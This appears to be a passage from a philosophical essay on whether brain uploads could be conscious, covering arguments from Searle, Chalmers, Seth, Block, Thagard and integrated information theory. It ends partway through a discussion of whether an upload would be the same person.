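In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Seth and colleagues explain that a simulation preserves a pattern of relations but discards the material. A simulated storm is therefore not a storm, because it has no water, while a calculation is still a calculation without the brass gears that first carried it out. The simulation argument works only if consciousness depends on its material, as storms and digestion do, so it assumes what it is meant to show. A functionalist who relies on the calculator also assumes the conclusion, by taking consciousness to be like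 calculation.

One reply tries to show that a simulated mind would be a real mind, just as a simulated calculator really calculates. *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) points out that brains evolved to move bodies, and that a simulated mind connected to the right machinery could produce actual movements. This is true of the brain's role in controlling the body, but it doesn't settle whether experience is part of that role or something else the tissue produces, as it produces heat.

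Pigliucci also doubts that anyone could make the functional copy of a brain that Chalmers assumes. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs the objection this way: a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to make a functional copy of a brain; we don't know how; so a conscious upload is not possible. In that form the objection fails, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it, as building an airplane was in 1800.

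*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats the storm comparison, along with one about a simulated kidney that filters no blood. It also claims that an AI is "transparent" because people can inspect all its code, while a true subject is "opaque" because it has a private inner life. If "opaque" means having private experiences, saying that an upload isn't opaque merely restates the conclusion that it isn't conscious. If it means that nobody can inspect the mechanism, the claim that a subject must be opaque is implausible, because a scanner that could read every state of a woman's brain would not stop her from feeling pain.

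### Who decides what a computer computes

Another objection is that computation exists only in how people interpret a machine. Searle says that a computer contains information only from the point of view of the people who program it and interpret its output, and that they could equally well describe a stomach as processing information. The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical object carries out every simple program.

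The trick is easy to perform. Take a program that goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock warms slightly in the sun, passing through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃. Call r₁ and r₃ "A" and call r₂ "B", and the rock has run the program. With enough labels it could run an emulation of someone's brain. The argument against functionalism is then:

1. What a physical system computes depends on how an observer interprets it.
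2. Whether a system is in pain does not depend on how an observer interprets it.
3. So being in pain cannot consist in performing a computation.

Functionalists reply that the rock hasn't run the program. Suppose the program should go from state A to state B if it receives a 0, but to state C if it receives a 1. Whoever labeled the rock fitted the labels to one history afterward, so the labels don't show what the rock would have done with the other input. According to Chalmers, a system has a given organization only if it has separate parts, each with the right range of possible states, and each part's next state depends on the others in the specified way. By that standard, a rock doesn't have the organization of a brain with 86 billion neurons.

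Kanai and Ma add that the states must be the system's own, meaning that changing one must have the right effect on what the system does next. Engineers could test an emulation by altering the number that represents one neuron's voltage and checking whether the other simulated neurons respond as real ones would. An enormous table that listed an answer to every possible question would fail this test because it contains no voltage to alter, so it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however human its answers.

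In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a difficulty for this reply. Imagine two machines that go through exactly the same motions. One has extra parts that would have acted if the inputs had been different, but they never move. If only that machine has the right organization, then idle parts determine whether a machine feels anything. Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts only if it helps to produce what actually happens, as a memory register does when the machine reads and rewrites it at every step. This excludes the idle extra parts. It is less clear what to conclude about real neurons that stay silent, since they too would have fired if something else had happened.

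Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind gives the observer objection a new form in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He accepts that a transistor settles into stable voltages without anyone's help, but says it takes a conscious "mapmaker" to treat a whole range of voltages as the symbol "1". The same sequence of voltages could represent a Beethoven symphony under one mapping and stock prices under another. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and so cannot produce it.

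The example does show that people decide what the voltages stand for, but not how they affect one another. If the music lover and the stock trader stopped interpreting the device, it would still go through the same changes for the same reasons, and the functionalist case for conscious uploads depends only on that pattern of causes. Likewise, turning a recording of a woman's neural activity into music would not make her headache any less real.

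Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, but the same is true of a neuron. Lerchner would say that pain in a brain is itself physical, so it can have physical effects. But then an emulation's pain, if it has any, could be part of the physical activity of its chips. He treats the two differently because he thinks the chips only manipulate symbols, which is the point in dispute. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system with the right physical makeup might be conscious.

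Some philosophers hold that a mechanism's own organization determines what it computes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against them by arguing that their view still groups physically different systems together, and that somebody has to do the grouping. But "metabolism" also groups physically different systems, such as bacteria and whales, and cells were metabolizing long before biologists invented the category. If grouping were enough to make a property depend on observers, the physical makeup that Lerchner thinks consciousness requires would depend on observers too.

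### Replacing neurons one at a time

The main argument for the other side turns gradual replacement into a thought experiment about consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of anything in particular. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. In outline, Chalmers argues as follows:

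1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same detailed organization as a conscious brain but no experience.
2. Surgeons could get from the brain to that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so that the organization, and with it the behavior, never changes.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. It is very unlikely to stop suddenly.
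5. It is very unlikely to fade.
6. So the silicon system is very probably conscious after all.

If consciousness stopped suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none. A surgeon could switch someone's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron with its replacement. The surgeon could also replace the neuron in smaller pieces, until the loss depended on a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a break like that.

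Chalmers argues against the idea that experience would fade by imagining himself at a basketball game with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Joe, who is halfway through the replacement, is at the same game. If experience fades, Joe might see only a tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and feel the mildest twinge. Yet he praises the vivid uniforms and complains about his throbbing head, because his brain is organized the same way as Chalmers's. Joe reasons normally and isn't confused, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to believe of a rational, conscious person.

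Searle had suggested that such a patient might want to shout that he is going blind but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere for this horrified thought to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before and, by assumption, the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

If the argument works, it shows that the silicon system has experiences but not that it has the same ones. It might see blue where Chalmers sees red. His second argument, about "dancing qualia", addresses this:

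1. Suppose the brain sees red and the silicon system sees blue.
2. Compare the systems at which surgeons have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. Some neighboring pair must differ noticeably, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.
3. Take the silicon circuit that makes the difference between that pair, and install it in the first system as a backup, with a switch that lets either circuit do the work.
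4. Flipping the switch changes the color the person experiences.
5. The person can't notice, because the organization is the same in both positions.
6. It is very unlikely that someone paying full attention would miss such a change, so the original supposition is probably false.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while the neurons continue to function in the same way. If experience depended on such details, the colors everyone sees might already be switching back and forth. In 1995 he considered this "dancing" argument more powerful than the one about fading, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading argument. He offers both as reasons to find the alternatives implausible, not as proofs.

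### Where the replacement argument can fail

A critic can deny that the replacement chip is possible. Lerchner shares Wang's worry that a chip might copy a neuron's electrical firing but not its chemistry, and compares such a chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release hormones. Chalmers already requires the chip to reproduce chemical outputs as well as electrical ones, and he would replace glia too if they matter. If no chip can do that, his principle is unaffected, because it concerns only systems that share the brain's organization. The objection would count more against uploading, since there would be no such system to run. But a critic who has granted that a perfect working emulation is possible would have to withdraw that concession to use this objection.

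Chips in a skull also differ from software on an ordinary computer. With one chip per neuron, the chips still affect one another as the neurons did. In a computer, a processor may update millions of simulated neurons in turn and keep their states in memory. Chalmers extends his series to cover this case by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons, then take on one another's tasks and keep written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He thinks experience would survive even this, though it wouldn't belong to the person doing the work. But the physical arrangement of causes changes a great deal along the way, so someone who accepts the silicon brain could reasonably reject this extension if they think the hardware's arrangement matters.

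Other critics accept that chips could replace neurons but reject what Chalmers says about the intermediate cases. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Someone who tilts a chair back a little at a time will eventually fall over suddenly. Chalmers anticipated such examples and replied that these systems still pass through every stage in between, however quickly. That is true of the chair, but if experience vanished over the replacement of a few dozen neurons, hardly anyone would be in Joe's position, and his case would be a weaker objection to the idea that replacing neurons with chips could end experience.

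Mogensen looks for an alternative to Joe's experience either stopping or fading. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and only brain activity counts. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what produces it is a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. There is then no definite fact about whether Joe has the full experience or none, so nobody who is definitely conscious is mistaken about their experience. This avoids both of Chalmers's alternatives, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen considers the assumption about whole-brain patterns the weakest part of his reply.

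The most damaging criticism concerns what people know about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if a replaced circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain, it isn't absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change. Mogensen reports a related point from Block. Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe because his brain is organized normally, but if Joe's introspection no longer tracks his experience, then something is wrong with him. Defining a healthy mind by its organization assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

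Actually doing the surgery wouldn't help. Chalmers admits that everyone knows the result in advance, since the patient will report that nothing changed. The chips guarantee that report whether or not the experience changes, so it should leave the odds where they were:

odds after the report = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)

Chalmers says he would come away even more convinced, and most people probably would if the patient were a friend. But the patient would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed, so the report isn't evidence. The argument has to rely on the general principle that rational people notice large changes in what they experience. All the support for that principle comes from people whose brains are made of neurons, so a critic can doubt that it applies to Joe. That doubt is coherent, but it means accepting that a thoughtful person could be completely wrong about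 whether he has a headache.

### "We cannot explain how silicon could be conscious"

Behind many of these arguments is a simpler thought. A chip moves electric charge around, and nobody can say how that could ever amount to the taste of coffee. As an argument, it runs:

1. Nobody can explain how a silicon system could be conscious.
2. So a silicon system cannot be conscious.

If this argument were valid, it would also show that brains aren't conscious, since nobody can explain how neurons produce the taste of coffee either. Chalmers says "the gap is just as wide in both cases." Better neuroscience may one day close the gap for neurons, but the same explanation might apply to silicon.

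The one real difference between the cases is that everyone knows from their own experience that at least one brain is conscious, and nobody knows this about any computer. We can therefore reasonably be more confident that a stranger's brain is conscious than that an upload is. This is a reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious, but it doesn't show that consciousness in an upload is impossible. Similarly, before anyone had seen an octopus, nobody had evidence that an animal with most of its neurons in its arms could solve puzzles, but that lack of evidence was no reason to conclude that it couldn't.

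A critic who claims that conscious uploads are impossible must therefore identify a property that brains have and no emulation could have, and give a reason to think that experience depends on it. Being made of carbon is such a property, but the critic would still have to explain why experience would depend on it. Kanai and Ma similarly ask anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to identify the structure it lacks. The demand is fair, but failing to meet it would not prove that uploads are conscious, because brains may have a relevant property that nobody has thought of yet.

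## Does consciousness need living tissue, a body or special hardware

Several scientists and philosophers think consciousness requires something that brains have and emulations lack. Their candidates include life, brain chemistry, energy use, physical feedback between parts, and a body. Some of these proposals, if correct, would mean that no program on a conventional computer will ever feel anything, while others would mean only that an upload needs different hardware or a good simulation of the body's internal organs.

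### Staying alive

*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, makes the most developed case that consciousness requires life. Seth defines biological naturalism as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. What a person sees is the brain's current best guess, which Seth calls a "controlled hallucination".

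The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body's state. Suppose a woman's brain predicts a temperature of 37°C, but the signals from her nerves indicate 36°C. Her brain could remove the mismatch by changing the prediction, but if it kept doing that she would freeze. Instead it makes her shiver until the signals match the prediction. Seth thinks emotions and moods depend on these predictions, and that this is why they feel good or bad. Other experiences may build on them, and perhaps on a formless feeling of being alive.

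To connect this with life itself, Seth uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In one form, it concerns the quantity

F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to its sensory signals s, so −ln p(s) measures how surprising they are. D measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best ones it could form from those signals. Since D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. An organism can't measure surprise directly, but it can lower F, either by improving its beliefs or by acting to make its signals less surprising. If it succeeds, it stays in the narrow range of states where it can survive.

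Seth argues that single cells do something similar when they rebuild their own parts and maintain their boundaries, a process called autopoiesis. Computers don't produce their own parts, but in a living brain, on his account, the processes that keep it alive can't be separated from those that compute.

He offers several pieces of evidence. Everything known to be conscious is alive. Some neurons seem to fire partly to stop damaging chemicals from their metabolism building up. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

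Nitric oxide is a real problem for anyone who wants to put chips in a skull, but a much smaller one for software. If a grid of points 10 micrometers apart were fine enough to track the gas, a human brain would need

1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10⁶ points per mm³ = 1.2 × 10¹² points

which is less than 1 percent of the number of synapses. Modelers could also add the energy supply of each neuron to an emulation. O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, summarizes Seth as saying that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. That may well be true, but it is a demand for a better model. To rule out a conscious upload, Seth needs the further claim that the metabolism has to be real.

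The evidence for that claim is weak. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within about ten seconds, but neurons without oxygen also stop signaling normally, so a functionalist would expect the same result. Consciousness doesn't seem to depend on self-production from moment to moment. In experiments that Hasker Davis and Larry Squire reviewed in 1984, animals whose brains could make very little new protein for several hours still moved around and learned, although they later forgot what they had learned. Their consciousness is inferred from their behavior, and protein is only one of the things a cell makes. But if experience depended closely on cells rebuilding themselves, one would expect a larger effect.

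Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, say a biological naturalist would have to show that the chosen feature is one only living things can have and that it makes a difference to consciousness. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of Seth's features are unique to living systems. Seth admits that his case "is not watertight". He thinks artificial consciousness would probably require a machine that is in some sense alive, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

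According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Seth also thinks that the failure of computational functionalism would very likely be enough to rule out conscious digital AI, even if life turned out to be irrelevant. But that failure, like Searle's conclusion, would still allow a computer to be conscious because of its hardware.

### Block's "meat machines"

The philosopher Ned Block, who devised the China brain, asks in the title of a recent paper, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" He distinguishes a computational role from whatever fills it, which he calls its realizer. An AND gate, for example, gives an output only when both its inputs are on. An engineer can build one from transistors or water pipes, so the same role can have different realizers. Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the realizers of the brain's computations, such as the electrochemical processes inside neurons.

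Someone who looks for the right roles will think a sophisticated AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a very simple animal, while someone who looks for the right realizers will think the opposite. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block in January 2026, says Block is open to the possibility that different chemical reactions could do the same job.

The realizers, the physical mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, might be computations too, since an ion channel also turns inputs into outputs. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports Block's answer that anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't a computation. An emulation could include more detail at each level, but its own realizers would still be transistors.

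Klatzmann and Doerig object that nobody could ever test this kind of biological naturalism, which they call "scientifically inert". If a chip processes information exactly as the brain tissue it replaced did, the patient will say the same things in every experiment. They point to a blind patient who reported seeing simple shapes when electrodes stimulated the visual part of the brain. On a view like Block's, the patient might have reported these experiences without having them, and no further report could show whether that was so.

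But for the same reason, the patient's reports can't confirm functionalism either. An untestable claim may still be true, but Klatzmann and Doerig do show that Block's hypothesis has little evidence behind it. The closest thing to confirmation would be a chemical process that was present whenever people reported an experience and absent whenever they didn't, as in sleep, under anesthesia or when they failed to notice something in front of them. Even then, a functionalist could say that the process matters only because of what it allows the brain to compute.

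The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has asked of all such views why biology should be essential for consciousness when it isn't for other things the brain does, such as controlling movement. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats the question. A chip can move a robot's arm, for example. Block could answer that movement is a matter of what a system does and experience isn't, but functionalists hold that experience is too.

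### The energy bill

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, starts from the fact that the mathematical theory of computing ignores energy, while every real brain or computer needs it. His argument runs:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. How a system gets and uses energy depends on what it is made of.
3. So information processing depends on what the system is made of.
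4. So substrate independence is false.

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy, but that is only 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network of the same size on ordinary computers would need half a gigawatt, which is as much as a nuclear power plant produces and far more than an animal could get from food.

Thagard grants that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. It doesn't carry over here. Thinking needs some material that can supply energy, but that doesn't mean it needs a particular one. A clock can tell the time using a spring, a falling weight or a battery, though each has its own limits.

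The half-gigawatt also measures the efficiency of particular machines. A detailed brain model that needed 37,500 to 62,500 H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, would draw

37,500 × 700 W ≈ 26 megawatts

62,500 × 700 W ≈ 44 megawatts

without counting cooling, which is less than a tenth of Thagard's figure. Chips that imitate the layout of a brain can use far less. IBM's TrueNorth has a million very simple artificial neurons and runs on 0.07 watts. As many neurons as a human brain has would take 86,000 such chips and about 6 kilowatts. Those neurons are much too simple for an emulation, but silicon clearly doesn't have a fixed energy cost per neuron. An upload wouldn't have to hunt for food either, since somebody else would pay for the electricity.

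Thagard is more convincing about gradual replacement, which he compares to the artificial heart. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik model in a person in 1982, but decades later they still used artificial hearts only as temporary replacements. Chips would have to fit inside the skull, match the timing of living cells and get power without overheating them. These are practical obstacles, and they don't apply to software in a data center.

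In a passage that Poczobut quotes in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, Thagard says it is possible that some future simulations will be conscious and equally plausible that they won't be. His argument would count against conscious simulations only if someone showed that experience depends on the kind of energy a brain uses. The little evidence there is suggests that it doesn't, since people stay conscious during a long fast, when the brain switches from glucose to ketones for much of its fuel.

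### When scales don't separate

In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain computes, but not like a digital computer. Their view, which they call biological computationalism, makes three claims. First, brain computation is a hybrid, because spikes are separate events but voltages, chemical gradients and electric fields vary continuously, and each affects the other. Second, it is "scale-inseparable", meaning that what happens in molecules, cells and whole networks can't be divided into hardware and software. Third, the brain computes this way because it has to save energy.

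Biological computationalism conflicts with what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, the assumption, on which whole brain emulation depends, that some level of detail is enough. If no level is enough, a model of neurons and synapses will behave wrongly and may also feel nothing. This prediction about behavior makes biological computationalism easier to test than Block's hypothesis.

Seth describes a suitable method, which is to test whether a high-level description of a system is "closed", meaning that knowing the finer details doesn't improve predictions at the high level. Engineers design computers to be closed, so a programmer can ignore the voltages in the chips. Researchers could record both the spikes in a piece of brain and something finer, such as the voltages along each neuron's branches, and check whether the finer data help predict later spikes. If finer data always helped,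 however fine the recording, that would strongly support Milinkovic and Aru.

So far the evidence is mixed. Neurons process signals in their branches, or dendrites, before the cell body combines them. Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum found in 2020 that in mice, anesthetics disconnect the upper dendrites of certain neurons from their cell bodies, which suggests a connection with consciousness. But as Klatzmann and Doerig point out, nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce what these dendrites do. Shiu's fly model had no dendrites and still predicted most of the feeding responses, so a model can leave out a great deal of detail and still predict at least some behavior.

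Continuous quantities are also less of an obstacle than they seem. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over 100 millivolts and random noise blurs it by 0.1 millivolts. The neuron then has about 1,000 distinguishable voltages, and a computer can record any of them with ten binary digits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More digits would only describe the noise. Milinkovic and Aru could reply that the digital version is a different computation even when its results match. But they would then no longer be making a prediction about behavior, and their view would be as hard to test as Block's.

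Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* quotes researchers who don't claim that consciousness requires living tissue. "We are not making a 'biology or nothing' argument," they say. In their view, a new kind of hardware could qualify if it computed in the same hybrid way as the brain, so anyone who wants a conscious machine should look for the right kind of physical system instead of the right program.

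### Integrated information

Under integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, hardware also determines whether a system is conscious, but it need not be alive. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

A simplified version of the calculation shows the idea. Take two switches, each on or off. In one device, each switch copies its own previous position. In another, each copies the other's. In both devices, the present positions reveal the previous ones completely, which is two bits of information. Now separate the switches and ask how much each one's position reveals about its own past:

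each copies itself: 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits lost

each copies the other: 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits lost

The self-copying device was just two separate switches, but the other device was a whole, because separating its parts destroyed something. For a larger system, Φ is based on the cut that does the least damage. A system of n parts can be cut into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. For the 302 neurons of a roundworm, that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰ cuts, too many to check, so nobody can calculate Φ exactly even for a worm.

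Two neurons that excite each other in the brain physically affect each other. When a conventional computer emulates them, each neuron is a number in a memory cell, and the cells don't affect each other. A processor reads one number, does a calculation, changes the other number and moves on to the next pair. The circuits are the same whether the computer is emulating a brain or working out a payroll. IIT counts only the physical interactions in the hardware, which divide into a great many small groups with hardly any feedback between them. According to IIT, a computer running even a perfect model of a brain would therefore have almost no consciousness. In 2024, Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues worked through a miniature example in which a small network formed a single whole, but a simple computer that exactly reproduced its behavior broke up into fragments.

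A functionalist would reply that the emulated neurons do affect each other, as an engineer could show by changing one of the numbers. The two sides disagree about whether the pattern of causes in a running program counts, or only the pattern in the circuits that run it. Proponents of IIT would agree with Chalmers that a brain of silicon neurons could be conscious, as long as each neuron was a separate circuit with the right physical connections. They would disagree with him if a single processor took over the work of all the neurons. IIT might therefore allow a conscious upload on neuromorphic hardware, which has physical circuits that imitate neurons and their connections.

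IIT explains why people can remain conscious after losing the cerebellum, even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. Its circuits mostly work side by side with little feedback, so its Φ should be low. The theory also inspired a useful medical test, in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The response is complex when people are awake or dreaming, and simple in dreamless sleep and under many anesthetics. But other theories can explain these results too. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium published a test of IIT and a rival theory on 256 people, and did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that IIT had predicted.

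Aaronson also objected in 2014 that, by IIT's own formula, a large enough grid of simple logic gates that did nothing interesting would be more conscious than a human. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Critics took this as a refutation of IIT, although, as with the China brain, the strangeness of the result doesn't prove it false.

A bigger difficulty is that IIT separates consciousness from behavior. Doerig and others showed in 2019 that for any network with feedback, an engineer can in principle build one without feedback that gives the same outputs. Under IIT the copy is not conscious, yet it would pass every test the original passed. Experiments on brains could make IIT more credible, for instance by confirming predictions that no rival theory makes, but they could not directly test what it implies about a computer.

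### A brain without a body

People who say that minds need bodies may mean either of two things. The weaker claim is that a brain needs the signals a body provides, which is almost certainly true of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues include bodily signals such as hormones among the inputs an emulation needs, along with light and sound. But a simulated body could supply them. For the liver, for example, it would only need to model what the organ does to the blood that reaches the brain, not every cell. Seth agrees that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too.

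The stronger claim is that part of the mind is in the body, so uploading only the brain would leave some of the person behind. The nearest real test is a complete spinal cord injury high in the neck. Patients lose feeling and voluntary movement below the neck and may need a machine to breathe, but they remain conscious and keep their memories and their sense of who they are. If much of the mind were in the limbs and trunk, or in the signals they exchange with the brain through the spinal cord, these patients should lose much of their minds.

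Their emotions may change somewhat. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. Many said their anger and fear had weakened, especially if the injury was high on the spine. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found a much smaller effect, and many of the people they studied still reported intense emotions. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they used to feel, so at most they suggest that bodily signals strengthen some emotions, which is what the weaker claim would predict.

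A spinal injury doesn't cut the brain off from the whole body. The vagus nerve connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord. Hormones still reach the brain through the blood, and patients can still feel and move their faces. Their brains also developed in bodies that worked normally. So these cases count against the idea that a mind needs limbs, but not that it needs organs. Heart transplants are weak evidence that it doesn't need nerve signals from the heart, since surgeons cut those nerves and the patient is still the same person afterward. But nobody has lost every connection between brain and body at once. Seth suggests that lab-grown clusters of brain cells, which have no body, may provide another test, but it is hard to know what they experience, if anything.

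To confirm the stronger claim, researchers would need to find a memory or ability that disappeared with a part of the body even when an artificial replacement sent the brain the same signals. An uploader could then scan that part too. The gut contains a few hundred million neurons, less than 1 percent as many as the brain, so including them would not make the scan much harder. The finding would rule out uploading only if the body also had to be alive.

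### The Copernican argument

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober have an argument against the idea that consciousness is peculiar to creatures like us. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth is at the center of everything. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same modesty to minds:

1. The universe is so large that many species with complex societies and technology have probably existed in it.
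2. If only human beings and their biological relatives were conscious, we would be remarkably lucky to have the right biology.
3. Without evidence, we should not assume that we are so lucky.
4. So we should assume by default that such aliens would be conscious too.

It would be odd if experience occurred with only one chemistry when others supported the same conversation, science and art. This gives some reason to doubt that consciousness needs the exact molecules in human neurons. The oddity would remain even if humans weren't lucky to be the conscious species. If one species in a thousand were conscious, everyone who wondered about the question would belong to that species.

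The argument about aliens gives no reason to doubt that consciousness needs life, because the aliens are alive. Seth can accept the whole argument, since he allows that life that isn't based on carbon might be conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't extend the same presumption of consciousness to most robots. They argue that if engineers design a machine to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, those signs are no longer good evidence of it, because the imitation explains them. This argument applies well to a language model trained on human writing, but less well to an upload, which would talk like a person because it reproduced the causes of that person's speech. The Copernican argument therefore supports consciousness in uploads more than in chatbots, though it doesn't show that a silicon system can be conscious. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*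 divides biological naturalism, the opposing view, into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling.

### What each view forbids

Critics who agree that consciousness is closely linked to biology can still disagree about which machines that link excludes. Saad notes that people often expect the possibility of conscious AI to depend on whether there is such a link (*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, 2024).

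| View | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seth's biological naturalism | Conscious programs on conventional computers | Artificial systems that are in some sense alive |
| Block's hypothesis, if true | Any machine without the right realizers, however well it computes | Machines with the right realizers, perhaps in a different chemistry |
| Thagard's energy argument | Nothing in principle | Conscious simulations, which he neither expects nor excludes |
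| Biological computationalism | Conscious programs on conventional digital computers | New hardware that computes as brains do |
| Integrated information theory | Significant consciousness in conventional computers | Hardware with enough physical feedback |
| Weak embodiment | Emulations with no bodily signals | Emulations with simulated bodies |
| Strong embodiment | Complete uploads made from the brain alone | Uploads that include the body |

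None of these views excludes every artificial mind. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says that biological views often allow that engineers could in theory build the missing features into an artificial system, though not with conventional computers. The views also conflict, since IIT makes life irrelevant to consciousness, while Seth's view implies that a silicon brain with plenty of feedback could still be unconscious. A critic therefore can't add up the support for each view as if it all favored one conclusion, although all of them give reason to doubt that an ordinary computer is enough.

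If they are right about that, a brain scan could still be useful, but the upload would need a machine built for the purpose. Under IIT, that might mean a physical circuit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Copying the person would then require building a second machine, not just copying a file to another general-purpose computer. Someone who only wanted to survive might not mind. An employer who wanted Hanson's cheap, disposable workers could still run them on ordinary computers, and on these views they would work just as well without feeling anything.

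## Would the upload be the same person

Suppose a woman called Clara is in hospital with only days to live. On Monday morning technicians scan her brain without harming it, and by the afternoon her upload is running. The patient lives until Friday. Nobody knows how to record a living brain this well, but the case is useful because two candidates for being Clara exist side by side for four days. Suppose also that the upload is conscious. It remembers Clara's childhood and believes that it is Clara, and the patient believes the same of herself. A critic can accept all this and still hold that Clara dies on Friday, and that the upload is someone else who seems to remember her life.

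### The copy objection

The objection relies on the difference between being exactly alike and being one and the same. Call Clara before the scan C, the patient on Tuesday P, and the upload on Tuesday U. The critic argues:

1. P = C, because a harmless scan doesn't turn anyone into someone else.
2. P ≠ U, because the patient is in a hospital bed and the upload isn't, and by now they are thinking different thoughts.
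3. So U ≠ C. If P and U were both identical to C, they would be identical to each other.
4. If the upload isn't Clara when the original survives, it isn't Clara when the scan destroys the original, since the technicians make it in the same way.
5. So a destructive scan leaves nobody who is Clara, which means that it kills her.
6. So a destructive scan can't give Clara what she wants when she wants to go on living.

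Chalmers discusses a shorter version that begins at step 3. Anyone who hopes to survive a destructive scan has to reject part of the argument, and supporters of the main theories of personal identity reject different parts.

| View | While both are alive | After the patient dies on Friday | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is an animal or a brain | The patient is Clara | Clara is dead | Nothing |
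| A person continues through memory and character, unless there are two successors | Neither is Clara, who ceased to exist on Monday | Somebody four days old has died | Steps 1 and 4 |
| A person continues as her closest successor | The patient is Clara | The upload becomes Clara, or Clara is dead, depending on the version | Step 4 |
| A person can branch | Both continue Clara | Clara continues as the upload | Step 3 |
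| A person is stretched out in time, as a road is in space | Two people who share a past | One is dead and the other is alive | The assumption that C was only one person |
| A person is a type, like a novel with many copies | One person in two copies | Clara survives, but her original copy is gone | Step 2 |
| Identity isn't what matters in survival | Both have what mattered to Clara on Monday | The upload still has it | Step 6 |

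### Memory and character

Most people who expect to survive uploading rely on psychological continuity, which goes back to John Locke. In the modern version of this idea, a later person is Clara if that person's memories, beliefs and character come from hers through the right sort of causal chain. The patient and the upload both meet this condition on Tuesday, so both would be Clara, which is impossible if they are two people.

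Philosophers usually repair the psychological-continuity theory with a rule against branching, so that continuity preserves a person only if there is a single successor. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that under this rule, even a scan that left Clara unharmed would end her existence once someone started her copy on a computer in another room. The patient would notice nothing, but she would be a new person with false memories. Olson adds that, for all anyone knows, Martians are secretly scanning and copying people now, so any reader could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence.

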